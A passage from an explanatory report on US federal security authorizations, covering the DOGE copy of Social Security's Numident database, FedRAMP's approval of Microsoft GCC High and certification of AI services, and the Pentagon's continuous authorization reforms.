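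OPM retired the system in August 2025. It said it no longer needed the weekly emails and had decided this before receiving the auditors' draft report. The auditors, however, described the retirement as a response to the problems they had raised. They then closed their recommendation that OPM authorize the system, since it was no longer in use.

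## The Social Security official who accepted the risk of a copied database in 2025

While OPM ran its email system without an authorization, an official at the Social Security Administration (SSA) signed one for a far more sensitive project. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a Trump administration cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led at first. Its staff at SSA wanted their own cloud copy of Numident, the database of everyone who has ever held a Social Security number. Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, later learned of the project and reported it to Congress in August 2025.

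Numident holds what people write on their applications for a Social Security card, including their date and place of birth, their citizenship, and their parents' names and numbers. Most of what outsiders know about the copy comes from Borges's complaint, *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (Government Accountability Project, 2025). His lawyers wrote it and attached more than two dozen pages of emails and memos. *DOGE Put Critical Social Security Data at Risk, Whistle-Blower Says* (Nehamas, 2025) quotes several of these documents, which The New York Times reviewed. The documents are fairly good evidence of who approved what, but weaker evidence of how the copy was protected, because Borges had no access to the environment and SSA disputes his description of it.

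### From the request to the memo

A federal judge barred DOGE staff from personal data held by SSA in March 2025, and the Supreme Court lifted the order on June 6. Four days later John Solly, a DOGE software engineer working at SSA, asked career staff for a cloud environment that could hold Numident. The stated purpose was to improve how SSA exchanges data, and Borges did not think such a project was inherently dangerous if it had proper controls. The next day the request changed to one for a test environment, and then to one for an environment where DOGE staff would have full administrative control.

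On June 12 a career official sent a "Risk Acceptance Request Form" to Aram Moghaddassi, who became SSA's chief information officer that month. According to the Government Accountability Project, the form listed four problems:

- The project had no ATO.
- The developers planned to import Numident, and could import any other live SSA data too.
- They would be able to open the system to the public.
- They could install cloud services that the government had not approved.

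The recommendations on the form were that the developers avoid live data, work with the division that normally administers SSA's cloud, and obtain an authorization to operate. On June 16, Joe Cunningham, the acting chief information security officer, told Moghaddassi that the request posed a high risk and that agency policy required the chief information officer's signature to accept that risk.

On June 23 staff approved administrative access but held back the data until they understood how they would monitor it. On June 25 Cunningham asked Michael Russo, a senior official aligned with DOGE, to approve copying the live records, and pointed out that nobody had anonymized them. Nehamas reported that Russo replied "Approved" in less than half an hour. Russo had been chief information officer until March but was an adviser by June, and it isn't clear why the request went to him. Borges also heard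 that the security office had barred live data from the test environment. If so, Russo overrode that decision, but the complaint offers only secondhand reports of it.

Moghaddassi signed a "Provisional Authorization to Operate" on July 15, apparently for this project. He wrote that he had determined "the business need is higher than the security risk associated with this implementation" and added, "I accept all risks associated with this implementation and operation."

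### The 35 to 65 percent estimate

The best-known number in the case comes from a September 2025 report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The staff wrote that an internal SSA assessment had put the likelihood of a breach with "catastrophic adverse effect" at 35 to 65 percent. The committee's press release, *Peters Report Finds that DOGE Continues to Operate Unchecked*, shortened this to a chance of "up to 65%".

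The estimate of 35 to 65 percent was probably less precise than it sounds. It applied only if SSA added no further controls, according to Biometric Update's *Senate report warns of DOGE's sweeping violations of privacy safeguards*, and none of the published accounts gives a time period. The complaint mentions an estimated risk score of 15. Many organizations score risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, so a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5 would give 15. The 35 to 65 percent range may well be the label for the middle band of a standard likelihood scale.

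The description of the impact also looks standard. CyberScoop's *Dem report concludes Department of Government Efficiency violates cybersecurity, privacy rules* quotes the assessment as including the loss of agency facilities "with fatalities to individuals", and it is hard to imagine how copying a database could cause that.

Even so, the risk was not small. A thief who stole Numident would have the details that banks and agencies use to identify people, and SSA could not get the file back. Borges told his superiors in August that SSA might, at worst, have to issue everyone a new number, and one of them acknowledged the possibility. Even a 1 percent chance of theft would have been a good reason to insist on anonymized data.

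### SSA's reply

SSA first responded through a spokesman, Nick Perrine, who told The New York Times that the data was in a long-standing environment "walled off from the internet", and that senior career officials had administrative access to it under the oversight of the security team. Frank Bisignano, the commissioner, then wrote to Senator Mike Crapo, the Republican chair of the Finance Committee. Bisignano (2025) wrote that, after a thorough review, he could confirm that nobody had accessed, leaked, hacked or shared Numident "in any unauthorized fashion".

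Borges objected that officials had authorized DOGE staff to hold a copy that SSA's security staff could not properly monitor. He had not alleged a breach. If Russo's email and Moghaddassi's memo were valid, DOGE's access was authorized, and Bisignano's denial of "unauthorized" access could be entirely true without answering the complaint.

The two sides also disagree about what the environment was. SSA told CyberScoop that the server had historically housed this data and that the agency monitored it continuously. But on August 11 an employee in the chief information officer's office told Borges about two cloud accounts that Moghaddassi owned. The employee wrote that the accounts followed SSA policy but were self-administered, not managed by the usual division. Both statements could be accurate. DOGE staff had asked for a private compartment inside SSA's existing Amazon cloud, so the cloud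 could be old and well guarded while the compartment was new. In that case it matters a great deal whether the agency's monitoring covered the compartment, and nobody has published evidence either way.

SSA's acting chief information security officer and chief legal counsel took part in its internal review, according to the Washington Examiner's *SSA tells Senate data remains secure after whistleblower allegations tied to DOGE* (2025). They presumably knew the systems well, but Borges's lawyers had alleged that the general counsel's office told employees not to answer his questions, which makes that office a poor choice to judge his complaint.

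### What investigators have established since

In his letter, which the Senate Finance Committee (2025) published, Crapo asked SSA how it had assessed the risk of letting certain employees transfer data. Garcia (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked SSA's acting inspector general to investigate all attempts by people associated with DOGE to access Numident. Senate Democrats called on SSA in their report to shut the environment down and audit how people had used it. But their staff relied heavily on whistleblowers for this part of the report, so it doesn't independently confirm much of Borges's account.

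On January 16, 2026, the Justice Department corrected statements it had made in the lawsuit over DOGE's access. According to OPB's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026), the department acknowledged that DOGE team members had shared data on outside servers, sent private records to DOGE staff outside the agency, and kept access to some data after the judge blocked it. Peters wrote to SSA that one team member had also signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political advocacy group without the proper approval.

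These government admissions support Borges's separate allegation that DOGE staff regained access in March 2025 despite the court order. They appear to concern events before the June copy, so they do not show that the copy was unsafe, but they do make SSA's assurances harder to rely on. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), several senators pointed out that the administration had repeatedly said DOGE had not compromised anyone's data.

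A second whistleblower came forward in March 2026, alleging that a former DOGE engineer had copied at least one restricted SSA database to a thumb drive and planned to use the data at a new job, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2026). SSA denied the allegation. The inspector general was investigating, and GAO was auditing DOGE's access to data, according to the Office of Representative Larson's *New Social Security whistleblower alleges DOGE worker improperly accessed*. This complaint is separate from Borges's and does not corroborate it.

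As of early December 2026, no inspector general, auditor or court appears to have published a finding on the June copy. The claims that the copy lacked independent monitoring and that approving it broke the law remain allegations, though documents support them.

### A signature from the same team

SSA may have satisfied the formal requirement. Under its policy, a high risk needed the chief information officer's acceptance, and he gave it in writing. He was also a federal official, as OMB requires.

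However, Moghaddassi signed 20 days after Russo approved the transfer. An employee had written that a colleague would copy the data "shortly", so live records were probably in the environment for days or weeks before anyone authorized its use. The June 12 form had listed the missing ATO as a problem, which would weaken any argument by SSA that an existing authorization for its cloud covered the new compartment. OPM made a similar argument about its email system.

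The wording is also weak, because accepting "all risks" does not show that Moghaddassi knew what they were. Neither the complaint nor Nehamas mentions an end date, a cap on users or any other condition, though "provisional" suggests that he meant the approval to be temporary. Tavenner's authorization for HealthCare.gov at least expired after six months and came with a testing schedule.

An authorizing official's job is to weigh business need against security risk, so Moghaddassi was making the right kind of comparison. But he needed to compare the project with the safer version his staff had proposed, which used anonymized data and the usual administrators. Anonymized records may have been useless for testing data exchanges about real people, but neither the complaint nor the press accounts include that argument from him. Nehamas found no explanation in the documents of why DOGE wanted the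 project at all.

Moghaddassi also had close ties to the people making the request. He had worked for DOGE at the Labor Department and then as a DOGE software engineer at SSA, before becoming chief information officer in the same month that Solly made the request. If the August 11 email is right, he also owned the accounts, which would make him something like the system owner as well as the authorizing official. The Senate Democrats described a pattern at several agencies in which DOGE associates became chief information officers and then approved requests from other DOGE employees. SSA answered that it has no DOGE employees, only agency employees, which establishes who employed them but leaves largely unclear whose project it was.

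Still, some closeness is normal, since an official with no stake in the mission would lose nothing by refusing everything. The assessment also worked, in that career staff identified the risk within two days of the first request and proposed ways to reduce it. But they could only advise, and everyone they had to persuade belonged to DOGE or was aligned with it. Neither the complaint nor the press coverage mentions the required privacy review, and Borges said nobody consulted him.

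### The people whose numbers were in the file

"In reality, it is the American people who assume the risk," Borges's lawyers wrote. An authorizing official can accept a risk to the agency's budget or reputation more or less on the agency's behalf. But if the copied data led to identity theft, the victims would spend years clearing their names, while the official who signed might lose nothing. People who distrusted HealthCare.gov could at least try to buy insurance elsewhere. Hardly anyone can live and work in the United States without a Social Security number, and people could not object to a copy they didn't know existed.

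The people whose records were in the database came closest to having a say through a lawsuit. Two unions and a retirees' group had persuaded a judge to block DOGE's access to the data, and Solly made his request four days after the Supreme Court set that order aside. When the worst outcome would fall on nearly everyone in the country, it is hard to defend leaving the decision to one official whose own team wants the project, even though seeking public comment on every test database would be absurd. A company deciding whether to release an AI model that could help someone attack a hospital or a bank is in a similar position, since many of the potential victims have never used its products.

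A named signer is supposed to answer for the decision later. The memo made Moghaddassi easy to identify, and Borges's lawyers named him to Congress six weeks after he signed it. But there is no public sign that he or Russo has faced any penalty over the copy. Hager (2025) reported in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* that key DOGE team members had moved into permanent jobs at SSA, including as its top technology officials. Borges had resigned in August, describing a hostile work environment. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026), the watchdog group American Oversight was suing SSA in November 2026 for records about DOGE's handling of Social Security data.

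## FedRAMP and the reuse of one authorization by many agencies

HealthCare.gov, OPM's networks and the Numident copy each belonged to one agency, whose own officials decided whether to run it. But dozens of agencies may use the same commercial cloud service, such as an email system on the vendor's computers, and it would be wasteful for each to test it from scratch. In 2011, OMB set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that they could share one security assessment. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program. FedRAMP's most contested known decision was to approve a Microsoft cloud in December 2024, even though its own reviewers had said they could not judge how secure it was.

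### One assessment, many signatures

Suppose a company wants to sell document storage to the government. On the traditional route, it puts the required safeguards in place, writes a security plan, and pays an accredited outside assessor to test the safeguards. An agency that wants the service, called the sponsor, reviews the results, and its authorizing official signs an ATO. FedRAMP's staff then check the package and list the service in an online Marketplace. A second agency can read the same package instead of commissioning its own tests, but its official still has to sign an ATO for that agency's use of the service.

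Vendors used to have another route, through a Joint Authorization Board made up of the chief information officers of GSA and the Defense and Homeland Security departments. The FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022 wrote the program into law and replaced the joint board with a FedRAMP Board, which mainly sets requirements. The changeover went badly, and FedRAMP (2025) later described itself as "operating in crisis" in the fall of 2024. The joint board had unexpectedly shut down for nearly a year, final authorizations were taking one to two years, and only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

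The act also created a "presumption of adequacy", which means an agency should treat the assessment in a FedRAMP package as good enough for its own authorization unless it has a particular reason not to. Under rules that FedRAMP (2026) brought into force in July, an agency may ask the vendor clarifying questions but may not demand extra material unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's ATO, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

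The agency's duties after signing are lighter than FedRAMP first proposed. In a May draft, FedRAMP (2026) would have required agencies to review each of a vendor's regular security reports, but the final rules only recommend it. Relaxing this duty is strange because agencies were already struggling with it. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services.

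### The cost of going first

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports what six agencies and 13 vendors said about getting a cloud service authorized. Their cost estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted different things and OMB had never told them what to count. Vendors said it was hard to find an agency to sponsor them. Agencies said they lacked the money and staff to act as sponsors, and that some vendors had incomplete documents.

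Agencies are understandably reluctant to sponsor a service. The sponsor does most of the government's work on a review that later agencies can reuse with little effort, and its official is the first to answer for the service if something goes wrong. It makes sense for an agency to wait for another to sponsor the service, but if every agency waits, the service has no sponsor. Nine agencies told GAO that they were using cloud services with no FedRAMP authorization. Even so, the 24 major agencies increased their use of the program by about 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023, and almost half of them said in an earlier GAO audit that it had improved the security of their data.

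A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, was announced in March 2025 and needs no sponsor. The vendor applies directly to FedRAMP and shows, with automated evidence where possible, that it meets a set of "Key Security Indicators". The vendor largely chooses and justifies its own security methods, according to *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. FedRAMP's application rules (2026) also require the vendor to have checked its package within the seven days before it applies. That should at least prevent a repeat of what happened at OPM, where assessors worked from a year-old security plan. FedRAMP 20x stopped being a pilot in June 2026, and FedRAMP will take no new applications on the old route after June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

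The program has become faster, though by less than one would think from the headline figures. It completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*. GSA (2025) announced that it had cut the time for an authorization from over a year to about five weeks. But a July 2025 post by FedRAMP (2025) gives "under five weeks" as the typical time its staff take to review a package that an agency has already approved. That figure excludes the months that the vendor, the assessor and the sponsor spend beforehand.

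FedRAMP 20x is still small. By November 3, 2026, FedRAMP had granted one full certification at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, and seven at the entry-level Class A (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). About two dozen more services held certifications from the pilot, and nearly 100 had started the process. Class A doesn't require much new evidence. A vendor can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, a common private-sector security audit (FedRAMP, 2026).

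### Microsoft's GCC High

In March 2026 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an account of how FedRAMP reviewed Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The account is based on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some anonymous.

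The Justice Department was the first to authorize the product. Its deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, had approved it by early 2020, after the department's reviewers and Microsoft's assessor found it acceptable. The department soon deployed it widely. FedRAMP began its review that April and asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show where data travels between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, reviewers could not tell whether messages were unprotected at some point along the way.

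Microsoft said that drawing diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption took place. One reviewer told ProPublica that the team never got past Exchange.

Microsoft said it had provided "comprehensive documentation". John Bergin, its main contact for the review, compared the requests to a "rock fetching exercise" and said there was no standard for the diagrams. His complaint may have been fair at first, but FedRAMP later gave Microsoft a template, and its reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that even Microsoft's engineers struggled to map its products, which contain decades-old code. Microsoft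 may therefore have been unable to draw the diagrams, which is about as concerning as being unwilling to.

The outside assessors Microsoft hired, Coalfire and then Kratos, apparently had the same trouble. A former reviewer said that both privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence because it knew they might not want to put them in a report for a paying client. Kratos denies this account, stands by its recommendation of GCC High, and "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation.

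GSA told ProPublica that being paid by the vendor does not inherently create a conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their obligations, and that an assessor with a problem should record it as a formal finding. The rule on formal findings is right, but if the reviewer's account is accurate, FedRAMP encouraged assessors to break it and learned of doubts that an agency relying on the official report would not have seen.

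In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers stole email from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorized. After a call with the White House's chief information security officer, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, believed he had support to stand firm. In October he ended the GCC High review. He wrote to Microsoft that his staff had spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions and still could not see the security gaps. Microsoft would have to start over if it wanted an authorization.

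Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticized FedRAMP's work. Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's permanent director the following summer and restarted the review with a new team. The team set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence, but reviewed only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found "fundamental" problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

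FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. The reviewers reasoned in their summary that a refusal would affect "multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H", and that authorizing it with continued government oversight was a "better value". In an attached cover report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and told agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

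Microsoft says it has met the conditions and that FedRAMP never sent it the team's criticisms. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said the program had made significant reforms since 2020. The conditions look weaker than those at HealthCare.gov, where Tavenner's authorization set a deadline for the missing tests. ProPublica mentions oversight and performance metrics, but no deadline for Microsoft to produce the diagrams. By March 2026 FedRAMP had only about two dozen employees left to check on Microsoft, and its director had described them as "entirely focused on" delivering authorizations.

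ProPublica reported no break-in to GCC High, but it did find that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain government clouds, including this one. Justice officials said they had not known this. The department allowed only US citizens to do such work, unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice. So there is good evidence that FedRAMP did not know how secure GCC High was, but much less evidence about how secure it was.

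### Approval after adoption

Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP reviewed it, and the Marketplace listed it as "in process", which was free advertising. Other agencies adopted it, and Microsoft sold it to defense contractors such as Boeing as meeting FedRAMP's standards. With no limit on new customers, every month of delay made refusal more disruptive, though the reviewers presumably saw holding out for the diagrams as the cautious choice. Refusal in 2020 would mainly have been a problem for the Justice Department, but by 2024 it would have left several agencies running a rejected product and put contractors at risk of violating Pentagon rules.

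FedRAMP was in some ways in a weaker position than OPM's director had been, because the running systems belonged to other agencies, whose own authorizations would have remained in place.

A reasonable argument for the approval is that rejecting GCC High might have made agencies less secure by driving them back to the old government-run data centers. The Justice Department considered GCC High an improvement on those centers. However, the passages ProPublica quotes from the summary are about disruption and do not compare the risks of GCC High with those of the old data centers.

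FedRAMP could have barred new agencies from adopting the product until the review was over. Under a milder restriction in the 2026 rules, agencies should not authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the vendor is "actively seeking" a higher certification. Microsoft was seeking authorization for GCC High for most of five years, so a similar rule would probably have done little to slow the product's adoption by agencies.

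### Relying on the first signature

Much of the checking behind GCC High's many approvals was secondhand. Justice had the assessor's report and its own evaluation, which Rogers still describes as rigorous. Other agencies took Justice's authorization as a sign that the product met federal standards. Bergin argued at the December 2023 meeting that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" what Justice and the assessor had found. FedRAMP approved the product largely because agencies were using it, and that approval gave more agencies a reason to use it. An official considering GCC High in 2025 would have seen far more signatures than Rogers saw in 2020, but FedRAMP's first question about encryption was still unanswered.

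Rogers also had a personal reason to want FedRAMP's approval. She had won praise for modernizing the department's technology, and without that approval she would have been the one to answer for any serious hack. Naming a responsible person is supposed to make that person careful before signing, but it can also make them an advocate for the product afterwards. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025, and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the job and her decisions about GCC High.

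Reuse is still a sensible idea. A small agency would hardly have got more from Microsoft than FedRAMP did in 480 hours, and one good review is better than a hundred poor ones. But someone has to be willing to reject a bad package, and it is no longer clear whose job that is. In 2024 the White House instructed FedRAMP to conduct "rigorous reviews". GSA now says that the program's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* describes the program as "not an oversight or enforcement body". Agencies are supposed to presume that the package is adequate, and many lack the staff to check it. An agency worried by GCC High's cover report today could ask Microsoft to clarify the package, but the agency's head or a delegate would have to justify any demand for a document beyond what FedRAMP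 requires.

### AI services since 2025

FedRAMP first gave generative AI priority in 2024, under a framework that covered chat interfaces, coding tools and image generators, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). It withdrew the framework in January 2025, citing one of President Trump's first executive orders, according to FedRAMP's change log (2026). That August, GSA (2025) announced a replacement that covered conversational AI services federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a service had to be in demand within the government, listed on GSA's main purchasing schedule, and able to meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months.

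OpenAI's ChatGPT was the first service on the priority list. FedRAMP offered vendors on the list extra help before and after authorization and exempted them from the pilot's submission deadline. By November 2026 ChatGPT held a pilot certification at Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government held one at Class B, roughly the old "low" level. Anthropic had begun the process. Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certification, for a service that GSA and the Department of Agriculture can now use.

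FedRAMP assesses the cloud service around the model, including who can log in, how the vendor protects data and keeps customers' data separate, and how quickly it repairs known flaws. It does not test the model's outputs or actions, so a service could earn a certification even if its model produces made-up legal citations or dangerous instructions. Agencies have to test for those problems separately.

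The pressures that helped GCC High could affect AI services too. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the government's enthusiasm for AI with its rush to the cloud 15 years ago, and points to agreements that offer agencies AI tools at favorable prices, which presumably speed up adoption. FedRAMP has said that agencies were already widely using pilot-certified services before the 2026 rules came out, though it lacked data on the extent of that use, as Will reported. In July 2026 it also stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse each certification, figures that would have helped outsiders see how many agencies rely on a particular AI service.

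## Authorizing officials and continuous authorization at the Pentagon

FedRAMP approved GCC High partly because so many agencies were already using it. At the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, people more often complain that authorizing officials keep useful software from soldiers for months or years. Parts of the military have been trying to authorize software continuously since 2018, and Congress recently set time limits for the officials' decisions.

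Carroll, a major who wrote *Outpaced* as a Space Force fellow at Georgetown, searched public sources and internal government databases for figures on how long authorizations take. She found no benchmarks for the whole process or any stage of it. Her brief is therefore qualitative, drawing on government documents, testimony, press reports and the experience of officials, program managers and contractors. It also follows a fictional drone-swarm project through the process. This evidence is enough to explain why delays happen, but not to establish how common they are or how much any reform has helped. Even honest estimates differ, because program managers count from the contract award and authorizing officials count from the arrival of a complete package.

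### Blame for breaches but not for delay

An authorizing official in the military answers to the department's chief information officer for security. A program manager, whose role is roughly that of the system owner, answers to the acquisition side of the department for delivering on time and within budget. The Pentagon separates the two roles so that nobody trades away security to meet a schedule. But according to Carroll, no mechanism holds an authorizing official accountable for the consequences of a delay. The official can always ask for another document without personal risk, but may be blamed for approving a system quickly if someone then breaks into it.

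It isn't clear how much authorizing officials personally risk when they approve a system. Archuleta resigned after the breach at OPM, but she ran the whole agency. Carroll gives no example of an authorizing official who lost a job over a system he or she had approved, though officials may still fear being blamed.

They also have far too much to read. Many are generals or civilians of similar rank, who may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. At least one project at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, ran into a backlog of more than a year. An official with that workload can't get to know every system, and so comes to treat a complete, familiar-looking package as a sign that the system is secure.

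The assessments behind the packages range from a physical audit of the system to a phone call. Assessors have asked programs that run in the cloud for documents about physical hardware. Carroll expects AI to widen the gap between what assessors ask for and the systems they assess, because few people who know the authorization process can also examine a model's training data, and developers can't produce some of the usual documents for a model.

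Some officials insist that a program put every applicable control in place before they sign, which for most military systems means several hundred controls. Carroll considers this rigid. The officials worry that a program will stop improving its security once it has its ATO, and OPM's long-overdue repairs suggest that this worry is reasonable. Their signature is often their only leverage. They could keep some of it by signing for a few months with deadlines attached, but each short approval would soon put the program back in the same queue.

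### Shopping for a signer

The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each covering an area such as aircraft, finance or logistics. A system that monitors buildings on an air base could fall under the official for civil engineering, the one for security forces, or both. No directory lists who covers what, and officials differ in the forms they use and the risks they tolerate. Program staff therefore ask around for an official willing to take their system, which people in the field call "authorizing official shopping". Much of this is just a search for an official with time, but it also favors those with a reputation for requiring less documentation or assessing risk less strictly.

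Carroll gives no count of how often programs pick a lenient official and no example of an insecure system authorized that way. Her evidence on delay is a little firmer. A cybersecurity firm that has run assessments for several federal organizations since 2016 surveyed 20 of its projects and found timelines of up to 36 months. In more than half of the projects, people had to wait for login credentials or access to a portal. People on every project that took over a year reported trouble finding out what the official wanted. The survey is unpublished and covers one firm's projects, which may not be typical.

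*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025), a Naval Postgraduate School study, reports somewhat shorter times. It draws on 17 interviews that graduate students held with Air Force and Navy personnel in late 2024. An authorization typically took six to 18 months, and some took 24. One part of the process, a series of 17 tasks that staff complete in order in the department's compliance database, can take from weeks to more than six months. Most people learned of their mistakes only at final approval, because offices follow different procedures and few staff have formal training.

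On both accounts, much of the waiting is unrelated to weighing risk. Carroll's first recommendation is that officials publish their areas of authority and the controls they consider critical, which would shorten the wait without lowering any standard. Contractors need this information early. GAO found in 2021 that three of five weapons programs it reviewed had no specific cybersecurity requirements in their contracts at award, and contractors said they could not tell what to build from phrases like "comply with the RMF" (the Risk Management Framework).

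### How continuous authorization works

Under an ordinary ATO, a significant change to a program may have to go back to the official, which is unworkable for a team that updates its software every week. In April 2018 Lauren Knausenberger, an Air Force authorizing official, approved the first "continuous ATO", for a software unit called Kessel Run, according to Rise8's *cATO Playbook* (2023). The approval covered how Kessel Run built and tested software, so updates that passed the tests could go out without a new signature.

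The Department of Defense (2022) extended the idea to the whole department in a memo, conceding that programs concentrated on getting an ATO and then fell short on monitoring. The memo required organizations to monitor their security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build security testing into the routine of writing and releasing software, a practice known as DevSecOps. The department's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* later turned these requirements into formal tests.

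In practice, the process starts with an ordinary authorization. Porchia and Finkenstadt describe the process at TRANSCOM, the command that moves troops and supplies. TRANSCOM runs a platform, a shared computing environment on which teams build applications. The platform went through the full framework, with a complete package and a security assessment for the authorizing official. Each application inherits about 80 percent of its controls, such as firewalls and login systems, from the platform. Its team must satisfy the rest, and the official still signs off on that part.

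From then on, most of the checking is automated. When a developer submits code, tools scan it for known vulnerabilities, and the release goes live unless it fails. Federal News Network reports that the Air Force's Platform One itself enforces most of the controls that an official would otherwise check. The department's guidance, quoted by MeriTalk, lets an organization keep deploying new parts of a system as long as they stay within risk tolerances agreed in advance.

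Monitoring continues after release. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) requires alerts for events that need immediate human attention, and automatic defensive actions that officials have approved in advance. Staff must also monitor each program's software bill of materials, a list of its components, so they can tell which programs contain a widely used component when someone discovers a flaw in it. The official can follow all this on a dashboard. A release that exceeds the agreed tolerance prompts another review, as do the event triggers in NIST's framework.

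The authorizing official can revoke a continuous authorization like any other. The U.S. Army also has separate officials for its networks. The Army's *Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025) aligned these officials' role with U.S. Cyber Command's power to direct operations on military networks, so a system could presumably lose its network connection while its own authorization remained valid.

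One weakness is that the team that writes the software also runs many of the tests. An opinion article in C4ISRNET (2024) recommends that each program have at least one dedicated technical assessor who works for the authorizing official. A second weakness is that automated checks catch only the kinds of problem that someone thought to check for. This is tolerable when each release resembles the last, but it would be much less so for a newly trained frontier model, which may be able to do things that none of the existing tests measure.

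### Why most systems still have an expiry date

Continuous authorization has worked best on mature platforms such as Kessel Run, Platform One and TRANSCOM's. Carroll found that nearly every claim of a very fast approval, including "ATO in a day", came from a program that had already paid for the automation and knew its authorizing official. A new company with an unfamiliar product gets little from continuous authorization because it still needs its first ATO.

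The evidence of success is also mostly about speed. Porchia and Finkenstadt say researchers still need to compare traditional, fast-track and continuous authorization, and none of these accounts compares how often intruders got into systems approved each way. It is reasonable to believe that good platforms release software faster, and plausible that they are also more secure because they patch faster, but nobody has measured the effect on security.

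*Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (FedTech, 2025) reports that nearly four years after the Pentagon's memo, experts still saw plenty to do. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll calls it one of the least consistently executed parts of the framework. Programs often do it by hand, and the same few staff also have to process new authorizations. Some programs are very old, and one executive told Naval Postgraduate School students about managing code from 1995. Security teams may also ask for administrative access to applications they don't understand, and then cause outages.

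Officials therefore fall back on ATOs of one to three years and reassess the system when the ATO expires. Some sign for only a year because the program has no guaranteed funding after that, and they doubt it could keep the system secure without money.

Between reviews, a team with an urgent patch has to decide whether it is a "significant" change, a term the rules leave vague. If it is, the patch may wait months for the official. If the team wrongly decides it isn't, it has to ask for forgiveness afterwards. The delay is the most damaging point in Carroll's account, because it is hard to defend a security review that holds up a security patch.

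### Reuse between the services

When a second military service wants to use software that another has already authorized, its authorizing official is supposed to reuse the first service's assessment where possible. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) gives guidance on this, and an earlier version required officials to document any refusal to accept another authorization and report it to a senior security officer. In practice, programs often give up and start again. The second official may not know that a reusable package exists, and has to ask the first for access to it. The package then turns out to use different forms and cover different controls. The official also gets no reward for reusing it. Any system that holds certain sensitive intelligence also needs an authorization from the intelligence agencies, which have their own rules.

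Congress has tried to change this. Its defense act for fiscal 2025 required the Pentagon to write a policy making officials accept security analysis from other parts of the military. Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 act adds mandatory timelines, appeals against delayed decisions, written justification for delays, and regular reports to Congress on approvals and denials. Carroll considers this section the only reform that changes what officials are accountable for. It applies to the military but not to the intelligence agencies.

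Carroll would go further. She proposes that for defined classes of system, an ATO from any military or intelligence official should let every service field the software, apart from a short list of exceptions such as nuclear command systems. This is hard to reconcile with her own findings, because if programs shop for lenient officials, automatic reuse would let the most lenient one decide for the entire military. She would guard against that by standardizing critical controls and having AI agents continuously attack the system to find its weaknesses. Both safeguards would have to be in place first, and the Pentagon has neither across all its services.

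### The 2025 construct and its first year

In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said she was "blowing up the RMF", the Risk Management Framework. That September the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a five-phase scheme that relies on automation and continuous monitoring. MeriTalk reported that the new scheme replaced the RMF.

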